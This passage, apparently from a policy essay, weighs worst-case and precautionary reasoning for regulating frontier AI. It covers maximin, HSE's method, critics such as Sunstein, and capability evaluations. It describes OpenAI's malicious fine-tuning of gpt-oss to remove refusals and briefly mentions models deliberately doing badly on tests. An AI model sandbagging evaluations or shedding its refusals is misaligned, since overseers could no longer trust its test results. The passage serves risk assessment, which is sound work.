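Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts maximin as one of several conservative rules for choosing under uncertainty. Another is minimax regret, under which the decision-maker works out how far each option falls short of the best one in each case, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the table above, this rule also favours safeguards, because their largest shortfall is 30, compared with 900 for deploying now.

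### When maximin is reasonable

Few people would run their lives by maximin, since the worst outcome of crossing a road is death. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that the rule is reasonable only in special circumstances. He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice, and added a fourth:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities of the outcomes, or have good reason to discount what they have.
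2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have outcomes they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

**Unknown probabilities.** Frontier AI largely meets this condition for extinction, as the 2023 collaboration showed, but it may not for other harms. *'We simply do not know'* distinguishes three kinds of hazard: those whose probability analysts can state, those for which they can give only a range, such as 1% to 10%, and those to which they can assign no probability. Some AI harms, such as an increase in ordinary cybercrime, probably belong to the second kind, and a regulator with a usable range has less need of maximin.

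Not everyone thinks this condition is necessary. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons to concentrate on bad outcomes. One is dislike of unknown probabilities. The other is a willingness to give worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are precise. The paper argues that the second is the better foundation for precaution. A regulator who took that view could stay cautious even if the experts came to agree. The regulator could also adopt a milder rule than maximin, giving the worst case extra weight but not all the weight.

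**Little interest in further gains.** This is the most doubtful condition. People hope frontier AI will bring new medicines, better public services and economic growth, and some of those gains would save lives. A government that banned deployment altogether would give up gains that many of its citizens value highly. The condition is much easier to meet when the precautions are modest. If safeguards delay a model by three months and leave most of its uses intact, people lose little. Gardiner's conditions therefore support modest safeguards far more strongly than a ban.

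**Unacceptable outcomes.** Extinction clearly qualifies. A loss of $100 billion, which counted as a catastrophe in the MIT survey, is bad, but a large economy could recover from it. Even when the threat is extinction, the cautious option must itself have an acceptable worst outcome. If the available safeguards could not contain a very powerful model, both rows of the table would end in disaster and only stopping would help. Stopping would mean giving up the gains, which raises the problem with the second condition again.

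Gardiner added the condition that outcomes be realistic because someone can always imagine one disaster that would follow from acting and another that would follow from not acting. A principle that took account of mere possibilities would both recommend and forbid the same action. Most philosophers who write about precaution make a similar demand, which Henry Shue called an "anti-paranoia requirement". It closely resembles HSE's requirement of good reason.

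In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) try to show how AI could kill all or almost all humans, because people in policy debates keep asking "but how?". They describe five pathways, one in which the killing is unintended and four in which a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself intends it. The scenarios help a regulator because each includes steps to examine. But a detailed story isn't evidence that its steps could happen, and Critch and Tsimerman say they hope to build public support for prevention. Much of the disagreement among experts is about whether extinction is realistic, and that question remains open.

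*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single decision rule captures precaution, and that the varied practices navigators use to stay safe fit our intuitions about it better. Even if this is right, Gardiner's conditions still show when one particular tool is suitable. HSE's own method is closer to a practice than to a formula.

### Frameworks that assume a limit nobody knows

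AI developers publish safety frameworks, documents that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they will apply if a model has them. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that these documents assume a limit on harm that nobody has established. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about extinction from AI, as part of a series in which authors give their own views.

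The argument starts from the premise that most projects can do only limited harm. A badly built bridge may collapse and kill the people on it, but it will not kill a billion people, and its builders know this before they begin. Developers of a frontier model do not know of any such limit. They can gather clever people, list every danger those people think of, and watch for the warning signs, but the list will be incomplete and they cannot tell what is missing.

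Collman and colleagues reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of early 2025. They compare developers to people crossing a minefield, who need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones they can't yet detect. Most of the frameworks dealt with risks that developers could already detect, and some dealt with improving detection, but they largely lacked provisions for risks that developers couldn't yet detect. DeepMind, for example, based its thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, and OpenAI tested against the worst case it knew of.

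Their clearest example is Anthropic's policy, which called for a compelling case that no threat left out of the company's evaluations posed a substantial risk. Yet the policy left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand that danger well enough. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic would have had a reason to leave persuasion out if it had shown the risk to be below some stated level, but that not understanding the risk is not a reason. A worst case built from a company's list of well-understood threats will therefore tend to be too mild.

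According to Anthropic's own page on its policy, the company has since rewritten it comprehensively, so this complaint may be out of date, but the general point doesn't depend on one version of one framework.

Collman and colleagues want each company to publish an estimate of the total risk it creates, including risk from causes nobody has thought of, and the amount of remaining risk it would accept. They think a company should halt if the risk exceeds the expected benefit. Their proposal is stricter than what the companies do, but it isn't maximin, because it weighs probabilities and benefits. It is also hard to reconcile with HSE's view of ignorance, which is that no calculation can cover a factor the assessor hasn't imagined. Collman and colleagues reply that an honest guess, revised as understanding improves, is better than silently treating the unknown part as zero.

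*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) presents a more formal version of this worry, quoting an earlier argument about choosing between a well-understood option and one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks alone will make the second option look better than it is. The argument depends on that condition. Some of AI's unexpected abilities have been useful and others dangerous, so a regulator would need some reason to expect the bad surprises to outweigh the good.

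Collman and colleagues give a regulator good grounds to move towards HSE's "worst case possible". But not knowing the limit of the harm doesn't show that there is no limit, so the regulator would still need a positive reason to think extinction could happen before choosing it as the worst case.

### Starting from destruction and looking for a way out

Most arguments about AI catastrophe begin with humanity surviving and ask what could go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin at the other end. They take a two-premise argument, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do they will destroy humanity, and ask how it could fail. They find four "survival stories":

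- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- It arrives with dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable the systems that have them.

By "destroy", Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mean extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to control their own lives, and they look ahead a few thousand years. Humanity needs only one of the four stories to come true, but they argue that each faces its own difficulty. Enormous amounts of money and talent are going into better AI, for instance, and a ban would need the agreement of countries that all stand to gain from breaking it. Under this framing, sceptics who call stories of destruction speculative have to defend stories of survival that may be just as speculative.

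If each of the four stories has a 50% chance of coming true when the others have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6%. For a chance of 0.13%, close to the sceptics' median in the 2023 collaboration, each story would need about an 81% chance, which is fairly confident but not absurdly so. Cappelen and colleagues say that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk, but whether 0.13% is significant depends on how low one sets Price's bar.

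Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects that the four stories may not be the only ones. Many superhuman systems might exist at once, for example, and the friendly ones might restrain the others. If the list leaves out ways to survive, the method overestimates the danger. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their estimate is an upper limit but doubt that it is far too high. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, objects that AI could have goals that conflict with ours and still not destroy us, just as rival countries coexist. The three reply that countries deter one another because their powers are comparable, and that humans may be unable to deter something vastly stronger.

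The reversal resembles how HSE treats a suspected carcinogen, but HSE assumes harm only after finding good reason for suspicion. The difficulty of explaining how humanity will survive the next few thousand years is weak evidence that a model due for release this year could cause human extinction.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Kate Vredenburgh's reply, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), relies on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, like a nuclear war that a few people with control of the weapons could start. An accumulative one builds up as AI spreads through the economy, politics and the armed forces and makes each more fragile, until some shock brings them down together. Her model for this is a financial crisis, which no single bank causes. Years of deregulation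 let banks hold less cash, each bank could still borrow from the others when it ran short, and the system looked sound until it failed.

This weakens some of the survival stories. A halt in technical progress would not protect people from AI of modest ability that had already spread everywhere. An early accident might not frighten governments into a ban, because a system that is slowly becoming fragile may withstand every shock until one breaks it. Vredenburgh recommends regular tests of resilience, like the stress tests that central banks run on commercial banks. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their long horizon already covers slow disasters, since AI that destroyed humanity over several centuries would count as extremely powerful by their definition.

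Vredenburgh then raises a problem for precaution itself: the principle has no rule for how much activity counts as one policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new frontier model adds a 0.05% chance of catastrophe and that a regulator acts only at 1%. A regulator who judged each release separately would approve them all, but one who judged them as a group would stop by the twenty-first, when the combined risk would exceed the limit. Vredenburgh finds nothing in the principle that settles which regulator is right, and the record on climate change makes her pessimistic about which view politicians will take.

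Cappelen and colleagues agree with her about politics but not about the ideal. They say that each year of development makes later development harder to reverse, because society comes to depend on AI, and that a decision-maker should count this as part of the harm of continuing. They add that the total risk must eventually exceed whatever level the principle allows, and that the principle then requires a ban, even if nobody can easily tell when that has happened. This is a large concession, because a regulator cannot enforce a limit without some way of estimating how much of it developers have already used.

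The choice of worst case depends on whether the regulator has a sudden or a gradual catastrophe in mind. A sudden one can involve a single model, so the regulator can apply controls to that model and the company that built it, through testing, security and restrictions on release. A gradual one has to involve many models and the institutions that rely on them, with controls such as limits on how far essential services may depend on AI. British safety law would handle a gradual catastrophe badly if a government copied it for AI, because it gives each employer duties for its own undertaking, and every developer could truthfully say that its latest model had added almost nothing to the danger.

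## The case against deciding by worst cases

Critics of worst-case reasoning object that it treats restraint as the safe option, although restraint can also kill people, and that it could justify almost any sacrifice to avoid a remote disaster. They also doubt that anyone has a sound basis for estimating the probabilities, and some think the precautionary principle is too vague or contradictory to guide a decision. Most of these criticisms predate the debate over AI and concerned chemicals, medicines and genetically modified food.

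### Worst cases on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a strong precautionary principle leads to no decision at all. By "strong" he meant a rule that requires regulation whenever an activity might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. The risk needs only slight scientific plausibility. In his view, regulation nearly always carries risks of the same kind, so the rule forbids the activity, the regulation and everything in between.

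He describes three ways in which regulation can do harm:

- It can deprive people of a benefit. A government that demands long testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients may die waiting for drugs that work.
- It can push people towards a different danger. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. When American officials considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would drive people from local water systems to private wells with even worse water.
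- Its cost can shorten lives, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. One estimate is a death for every $7.25 million of spending, though researchers dispute the link.

The arsenic limit would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from five to more than 100 lives a year. If every $7.25 million of spending leads to one death, the limit could also have caused nearly thirty deaths a year. An official deciding by the worst case could therefore have adopted the limit for fear of arsenic or rejected it for fear of the deaths caused by the spending.

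Another of Sunstein's examples is very close to HSE's own. When scientists don't know whether low doses of a toxic substance are harmful, a regulator may assume they are as a precaution, as HSE does with a suspected carcinogen. But some evidence suggests that many substances that are harmful in high doses are beneficial in low ones. Strictly controlling low doses of such a substance would cause illness and death.

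Restraint in frontier AI could end badly if a less careful developer took the lead while a careful one waited, or if a delayed model would have helped find a cure. The table below adds the less careful developer to the invented payoffs used earlier to explain maximin.

| | Model is harmless | Model could do serious damage | Model could cause a catastrophe | Careless rival leads if there is a delay | Worst outcome |
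|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 100 | 20 | −1,000 | 60 | −1,000 |
| Deploy with costly safeguards | 70 | 50 | −100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

The worst outcomes are now equal, so maximin can no longer separate the two options. A ban wouldn't help, because the rival would take the lead then as well. Changing the new −1,000 to −990 would tip maximin towards the safeguards, and −1,010 would tip it towards deploying now, but nobody can estimate how bad a catastrophe would be to within 1%. The choice depends on which disaster is more likely, and maximin was attractive because it seemed to make such comparisons unnecessary. Leaving the two milder cases aside, safeguards have the higher average only if a catastrophic model is at least 1.2 times as likely as the careless rival.

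Supporters of precaution can answer that the new column should count only if its outcomes are realistic, as Gardiner required, and that it depends on several assumptions. The rival must be close behind and less careful, the delay must be long enough for the rival to overtake, and deploying now must prevent the rival's catastrophe. If the rival would build a disastrous model anyway, deploying now also ends at −1,000, so the delay has made nothing worse. A delayed cure is a much more believable harm, but even millions of deaths from disease are fewer than extinction would cause, so maximin would still favour the safeguards. The paralysis argument is therefore strongest where the harms on each side are similar in size, as they were with arsenic.

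In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, Andy Stirling (2016) insists that precaution applies equally to every option, including doing nothing, and that officials misuse it when they apply it only to options they dislike. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) likewise say that regulators should apply precaution to precautionary measures themselves. They add that a narrow view of the problem misleads people under any decision rule. An official who does a cost-benefit analysis of a pesticide but forgets about famine will also get the wrong answer.

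Sunstein anticipated this reply, writing that once regulators weigh the risks on every side, the principle is hard to tell apart from ordinary balancing. He is probably right, but that matters more to people who want a distinctive principle than to a regulator who wants a sensible decision. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong version differently, as a rule that makes firms research the risks by requiring them to prove safety. The rule establishes who should produce the evidence, but not what a regulator should do if nobody can.

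Sunstein (2024) returned to the subject in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, with AI among his examples. He warned against eliminating the worst case if doing so would be very costly or risky, give up huge benefits, or create uncertain risks of its own. *‘We simply do not know’*, part of the same article, describes a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards that might each be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and an equal number of lesser hazards, some of them 90% likely. Removing any one hazard is expensive. A society that followed maximin would start with the possible catastrophes, and removing just one might leave it no resources for the near-certain harms. A government worried about AI also has to consider pandemics and nuclear war.

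Yet Sunstein ends by accepting strong protective measures, including for AI, where a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting would be imprudent. He objects to choosing such measures without considering their downsides.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

A regulator who weighs outcomes by their probability faces a different problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a much larger sum tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will pay, the mugger only has to promise more than a quadrillion times what the wallet is worth. If Pascal decides by multiplying probability by value, he should then hand over the wallet.

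Critics see the same trick in arguments that multiply a speculative chance of AI catastrophe by the value of humanity's survival. These arguments resemble the mugging only if the regulator counts everyone who might live in future, because their number has no obvious limit and tiny probabilities can then dominate the calculation. If the regulator counts only people now alive, the loss cannot exceed about eight billion deaths. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to 0.008 expected deaths, which would justify very little, while the 0.12% that the sceptics gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration is equivalent to almost 10 million, which would justify a great deal. Maximin is more vulnerable to the mugging because it ignores probability altogether.

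The usual defence is the *de minimis* rule, under which a regulator ignores any risk whose probability is below a cut-off. Sandin and colleagues show why one is needed with an imaginary food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, that has a 1 in 10^19 chance of giving a person cancer over a 70-year life. A rule against anything that might cause cancer would ban it, even though the chance of a single case would be below one in a billion if everyone on Earth ate it.

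Sandin and colleagues would first discard risks below a probability threshold, then apply precaution to the rest. The regulator then needs to know only whether a probability is above or below the threshold, which is easier than estimating it. The US Food and Drug Administration adopted this idea in the early 1980s, when the law banned every food additive that caused cancer, however small the risk. According to Sunstein, the agency interpreted the ban as applying only to risks above one in a million.

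It is hard to justify one probability cut-off over another. If the cut-off is one in a million, a risk of 1 in 900,000 gets full attention and a risk of 1 in 1,100,000 gets none. Some writers would instead ignore any probability too small for scientists to detect. That rule would automatically exclude extinction from AI, since nobody can measure the frequency of something that has never happened.

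People can also evade a cut-off by dividing one risk into many. Suppose a company's AI models carry a 1% chance of catastrophe in total. If the company assesses 20,000 uses of them separately, each has a chance of about one in two million, and all pass. The same problem arises in Vredenburgh's example of a regulator who approves one model after another. An analyst can also split a risk accidentally by describing scenarios in more detail. A biological attack might be likely enough to count, while every particular combination of pathogen, attacker and city is too unlikely.

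The remedy is to apply the cut-off to the total probability of the outcome, however it comes about. Somebody must then decide whether the total covers one model, one company or the whole industry, and a limit for the industry doesn't set how much of the risk each company may create.

Price avoids a fixed cut-off by making the tolerable probability fall as the harm grows. This is less arbitrary, but it can leave Pascal open to the mugger again. If the tolerable probability is some constant *k* divided by the loss *L*, then a risk with probability *p* is too high whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *k*, so Pascal is again multiplying probability by loss. Even if the tolerable probability falls more slowly than this, the mugger can keep raising the stakes until it drops below whatever chance Pascal cannot rule out. Setting a minimum tolerable probability would stop him, but that minimum would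 be another arbitrary number.

A better defence is to ask for evidence. The mugger has given Pascal no reason to believe him, and promising more money doesn't provide one. Similarly, someone who claims that a model could end the world should have to explain how. That requirement will exclude dangers that are considered only because the claimed loss is so large, though it won't exclude every remote danger.

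### Whether the numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters have no sound method for estimating the probability of human extinction by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but extinction by AI has no comparable record and no established theory from which to derive a probability, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement. Nor can anyone check that judgement, because a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can distinguish a 1% chance of extinction from a much smaller one. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

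*‘We simply do not know’* expresses similar doubts. It suggests that nobody has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Some economists reply that people reveal their probabilities through their choices. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also reveal probabilities when they react to traffic, but still face real uncertainty.

Giandomenico Majone (2002), in *What Price Safety?*, doubts that probabilities are ever completely unknown. If people have no idea which of several events will happen, he argues, they must regard them all as equally likely. Sunstein calls this assumption arbitrary, and the probabilities it produces do depend on how the events are divided. If the possible events are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", catastrophe has a probability of one half. Dividing catastrophe into misuse, accident and loss of control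 raises the probability to three quarters, although nobody has learned anything. Majone is more persuasive when he says that regulators are seldom completely ignorant and should weigh all the information they have by its reliability.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose an alternative to policies built around catastrophe. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations must change how they work before they can make much use of it. They would prioritise resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and would rather strengthen defences than restrict who may build powerful models. They think restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and leave society more exposed if one of them fails.

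The criticism of the risk estimates weakens the case for precaution less than it seems to, because HSE's method and Gardiner's defence of maximin are both meant for cases without reliable probabilities. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, extinction is such a case. They have shown that nobody knows the size of the risk, not that the risk is small. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a rule that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until regulators can easily quantify its costs and benefits. But deciding which risks are "meaningful" takes some judgement of likelihood, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such judgements.

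Resilience is useful whichever camp is right, but it helps most with damage that society can survive. Recovery from extinction is impossible, so the defences would have to stop the disaster before it was complete. Slow adoption is also only partly reassuring, because a criminal can use a new model the day it is released, even though a hospital may take ten years to reorganise around AI. Defenders can use it that day too, but they have more to protect. Forecasters have already underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that defences will have time to catch up.

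### Whether the principle is coherent

Majone complained that the precautionary principle had no clear definition. One legal scholar had counted 11 meanings of it in German policy debates alone, and the treaty that made it a basis of European environmental policy didn't define it. His main objection was that caution has no natural stopping point. A toxicologist can assume that no dose is safe, then test the most sensitive species, then the most sensitive strain, then the most sensitive animal, and the only consistent place to stop is zero exposure.

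Majone also objected to deciding by the largest possible loss. Suppose one option causes a loss of 1 whatever happens, and another causes a loss of 1.1 if some event occurs and no loss otherwise. A regulator who minimises the largest possible loss must choose the first option, even if the event has only a one in a thousand chance of occurring. Majone preferred to multiply losses by their probabilities. He made an exception for unlimited losses, such as the threat of serious and irreversible damage, where he thought the precautionary principle could be useful. Extinction is the obvious candidate for this exception.

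Majone feared that governments would exploit the vagueness to protect their own industries. The European Community banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, although its own scientific experts had found no significant harm from their proper use. After the European Parliament objected to relaxing the ban, the European Commission cancelled the experts' remaining meetings. The United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the Community. Its appeal judges held that general studies weren't enough without evidence on the particular risk at issue. They also held that the ban couldn't be justified merely because science can never prove a substance completely safe.

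Sandin and colleagues accept that the precautionary principle is often vague, and that some rival rules are clearer because courts and officials have spent years interpreting them. But they think governments can fix this by specifying which threats the principle covers, how much evidence it requires, what sort of action should follow, and whether that action is compulsory. Stirling goes further and denies that precaution was ever meant to settle decisions by itself. Proportionality is also vague without a method for applying it, and few people call it incoherent for that reason. Stirling sees precaution as a process in which regulators consider more options, kinds of evidence and possible surprises. It can steer innovation without stopping it, as when limits on nuclear power help renewable energy.

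Stirling answers the charge of vagueness by greatly limiting what the precautionary principle can decide. A regulator who has carefully examined every option must still approve or refuse the model, and on Stirling's account the principle alone doesn't determine which.

Martin Peterson, one of the philosophers who wrote the 2002 defence with Sandin, later concluded that precaution could not work as a decision rule at all. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out his proof, published in 2006, that four conditions contradict one another:

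- **Precaution.** If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other, provided that the outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- **Dominance.** Never prefer an option to one that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
- **Total order.** Rank all the options consistently, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
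- **The Archimedean condition.** If ordinary outcomes become somewhat worse on average, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome can exactly make up for it.

Peterson kept the other three conditions and rejected precaution. Boyer-Kassem objects that the proof assumes the decision-maker can list every possible outcome, which is often impossible in the cases where people most want precaution. He also rejects the Archimedean condition, because calling an outcome fatal means that no ordinary benefit can compensate for it. If he is right, the proof fails, though he only conjectures that a coherent rule exists. His second objection is hard to reconcile with the fact that governments make such trades all the time, for example when they build roads knowing that some people will die on them.

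### Which objections apply to HSE's version

Peterson's proof doesn't apply to HSE's method, because HSE has no rule requiring the option with the lower chance of death to be chosen. HSE and ILGRA also answer most of the questions that Sandin and colleagues say a usable precautionary principle must settle, by setting conditions on harm, evidence and proportionality.

HSE's requirement for good reason to believe that harm might occur gives less protection against the paralysis argument than one might expect. A plausible causal hypothesis meets it, even if the likelihood of harm is remote, and the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein criticises also requires some plausibility. The bigger difference is that once the requirement is met, HSE does not presume in favour of strict controls regardless of cost.

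The way HSE weighs the drawbacks of a precaution would still need to change for AI. The gross disproportion test from *Edwards* was not designed to count harms caused by restraint, such as a patient who dies because a model arrived late or a disaster caused by a rival who got ahead. A government deciding whether to allow a frontier model has to consider such harms, so it would need scenarios for restraint as well as for deployment, and would need to require good reason for both equally.

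An unsupported claim like the mugger's would fail HSE's test, but a well-argued yet extremely unlikely route to catastrophe could pass it. HSE sets no minimum probability, so it would have to rely on proportionality to keep the response reasonable.

Majone's complaint about stopping points applies fully to HSE, because R2P2 doesn't say how far to move towards the "worst case possible". For a frontier model, the furthest point is human extinction. The trade judges' demand for evidence on the particular risk suggests one way to stop sooner: assuming only the harms that a given model shows some sign of being able to cause.

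## The case for deriving the worst case from capability evaluations

One way to stop the worst case from growing to include human extinction is to limit it to what a model can do. Testers measure the model's dangerous abilities, add a margin for whatever the tests missed, and assume that someone will use the model to do harm at that level. If a model can help a novice break into a small company's network, its worst case is a large number of such break-ins. The worst case would include extinction only if tests revealed an ability that could plausibly lead to it.

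These tests are called capability evaluations, and AI developers already build their safety frameworks around them. They are also a suitable way to find HSE's credible scenario, though developers don't present them as one. A test result is empirical evidence, which HSE's first condition requires, and the RPC wants departments to reduce uncertainty before they rely on precaution. The two camps can also agree on test results, because a sceptic and a worried researcher whose forecasts for 2100 differ by a factor of 160 may still accept the same score for a model released next month.

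### From a test to a worst case

The method has five steps:

1. Describe how the harm would come about.
2. Identify the ability that the model would have to contribute.
3. Test the model for that ability, and try hard to draw it out.
4. Add a margin for what the test missed and for progress before the next test.
5. Assume that someone misuses the model, or that it fails, at that level.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides the route to a catastrophe into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the ability as the hazard because it has good uses as well as bad ones. The same knowledge of biology can help a medical researcher. HSE uses "hazard" in much the same way.

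Writing out the route also shows which ability to test. A criminal planning a ransomware attack, which locks a company's files until it pays, has to find a target, write a convincing email, build the malicious software and collect the money. If most would-be criminals fail at building the software, a model that writes better emails changes little, and testers should concentrate on whether the model can help build the software.

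The third step depends on elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its eventual users will have. A low score may then reflect weak testing. HSE gives some weight to repeated thorough searches that find nothing, but a search for dangerous abilities is thorough only if the elicitation is strong.

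Even a thorough search for a model's dangerous capabilities needs a margin for later improvements. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes such a margin in its sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. An imaginary developer argues that its model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, and for further training that uses over 10% of the computing power spent on the initial training. Once progress has used up these allowances, the developer must write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and don't claim that these margins would be enough.

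Nobody has a formula for the right size of margin, and recent progress suggests that a small one won't last. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A regulator who had based a year's rules on GPT-5's score plus 20 percentage points would have had to start again after three months. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of its framework, which amounts to a margin of one whole level.

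A model might also deliberately do badly in a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) offers a choice between finding a test method that overcomes this and assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability.

In the last step, the assessor has to leave the model's safeguards out of the scenario, because HSE treats the choice of protection as a separate decision. If a developer counted a model's refusals when working out the worst case, the refusals would make it look mild, and someone could then cite that as a reason to weaken the refusals.

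### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI followed most of these steps before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Anyone can download gpt-oss, run it privately and retrain it, and OpenAI has no practical way to monitor its use or withdraw it. Developers of such models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker would retrain it first. They therefore retrained gpt-oss themselves, a process they called malicious fine-tuning.

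They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, a computing budget of over a million dollars and the ability to collect specialised training data, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to refuse almost no unsafe requests, without damaging its other abilities. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and at hacking. For hacking, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text.

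On one set of questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored roughly zero because it always refused to answer. The retrained version scored higher than the approximate score of human experts. Testing only the released version would have shown how well it refused, but not how well it could answer the questions.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its High level, to see how dangerous gpt-oss could be in absolute terms. They also compared it with open-weight models that attackers could already download (DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi series) to see how much danger the release would add.

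In biology, the retrained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by a single point, and scored below it on the rest. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the team had trained it specifically for this. On outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

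The hacking practice made hardly any difference, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In simulated computer networks, every model failed completely unless it received hints. The models failed mostly because they managed their time badly, struggled with their tools and gave up too early on promising approaches, rather than because they lacked hacking knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. They say these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

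The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss, because the team retrained only its own model and so underestimated what an attacker could get out of the others. The absolute result could understate the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that an attacker might restore some of the biological material that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. They have some evidence that restoring it wouldn't achieve much quickly. A similar OpenAI model, trained without the same reduction in biological material, did no better in biology than its general ability would predict.

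METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release (METR, 2025). It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted. METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of the six it considered most urgent. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them.

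The missing criteria weaken the absolute comparison, which relies on the claims that gpt-oss was no more capable overall than o3 and that o3 was below High. Outsiders can check the first claim against the published scores but have to take the second largely on trust. They have some reason to want the details, because METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. METR's review was also limited, because OpenAI ruled out recommendations that would take more than 14 business days, approved the text before publication, and did not ask about actors better funded than its imagined attacker. The study's worst case would not cover a biology company that retrained the model extensively and then shared the result.

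### How developers word their thresholds

A test result leads to action only once someone has decided what score is too high. Developers do this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while a Critical one creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

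OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic revises its policy more often. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and has separate thresholds for known (CB-1) and novel (CB-2) chemical or biological weapons.

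| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Give meaningful help to people with a basic technical background in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
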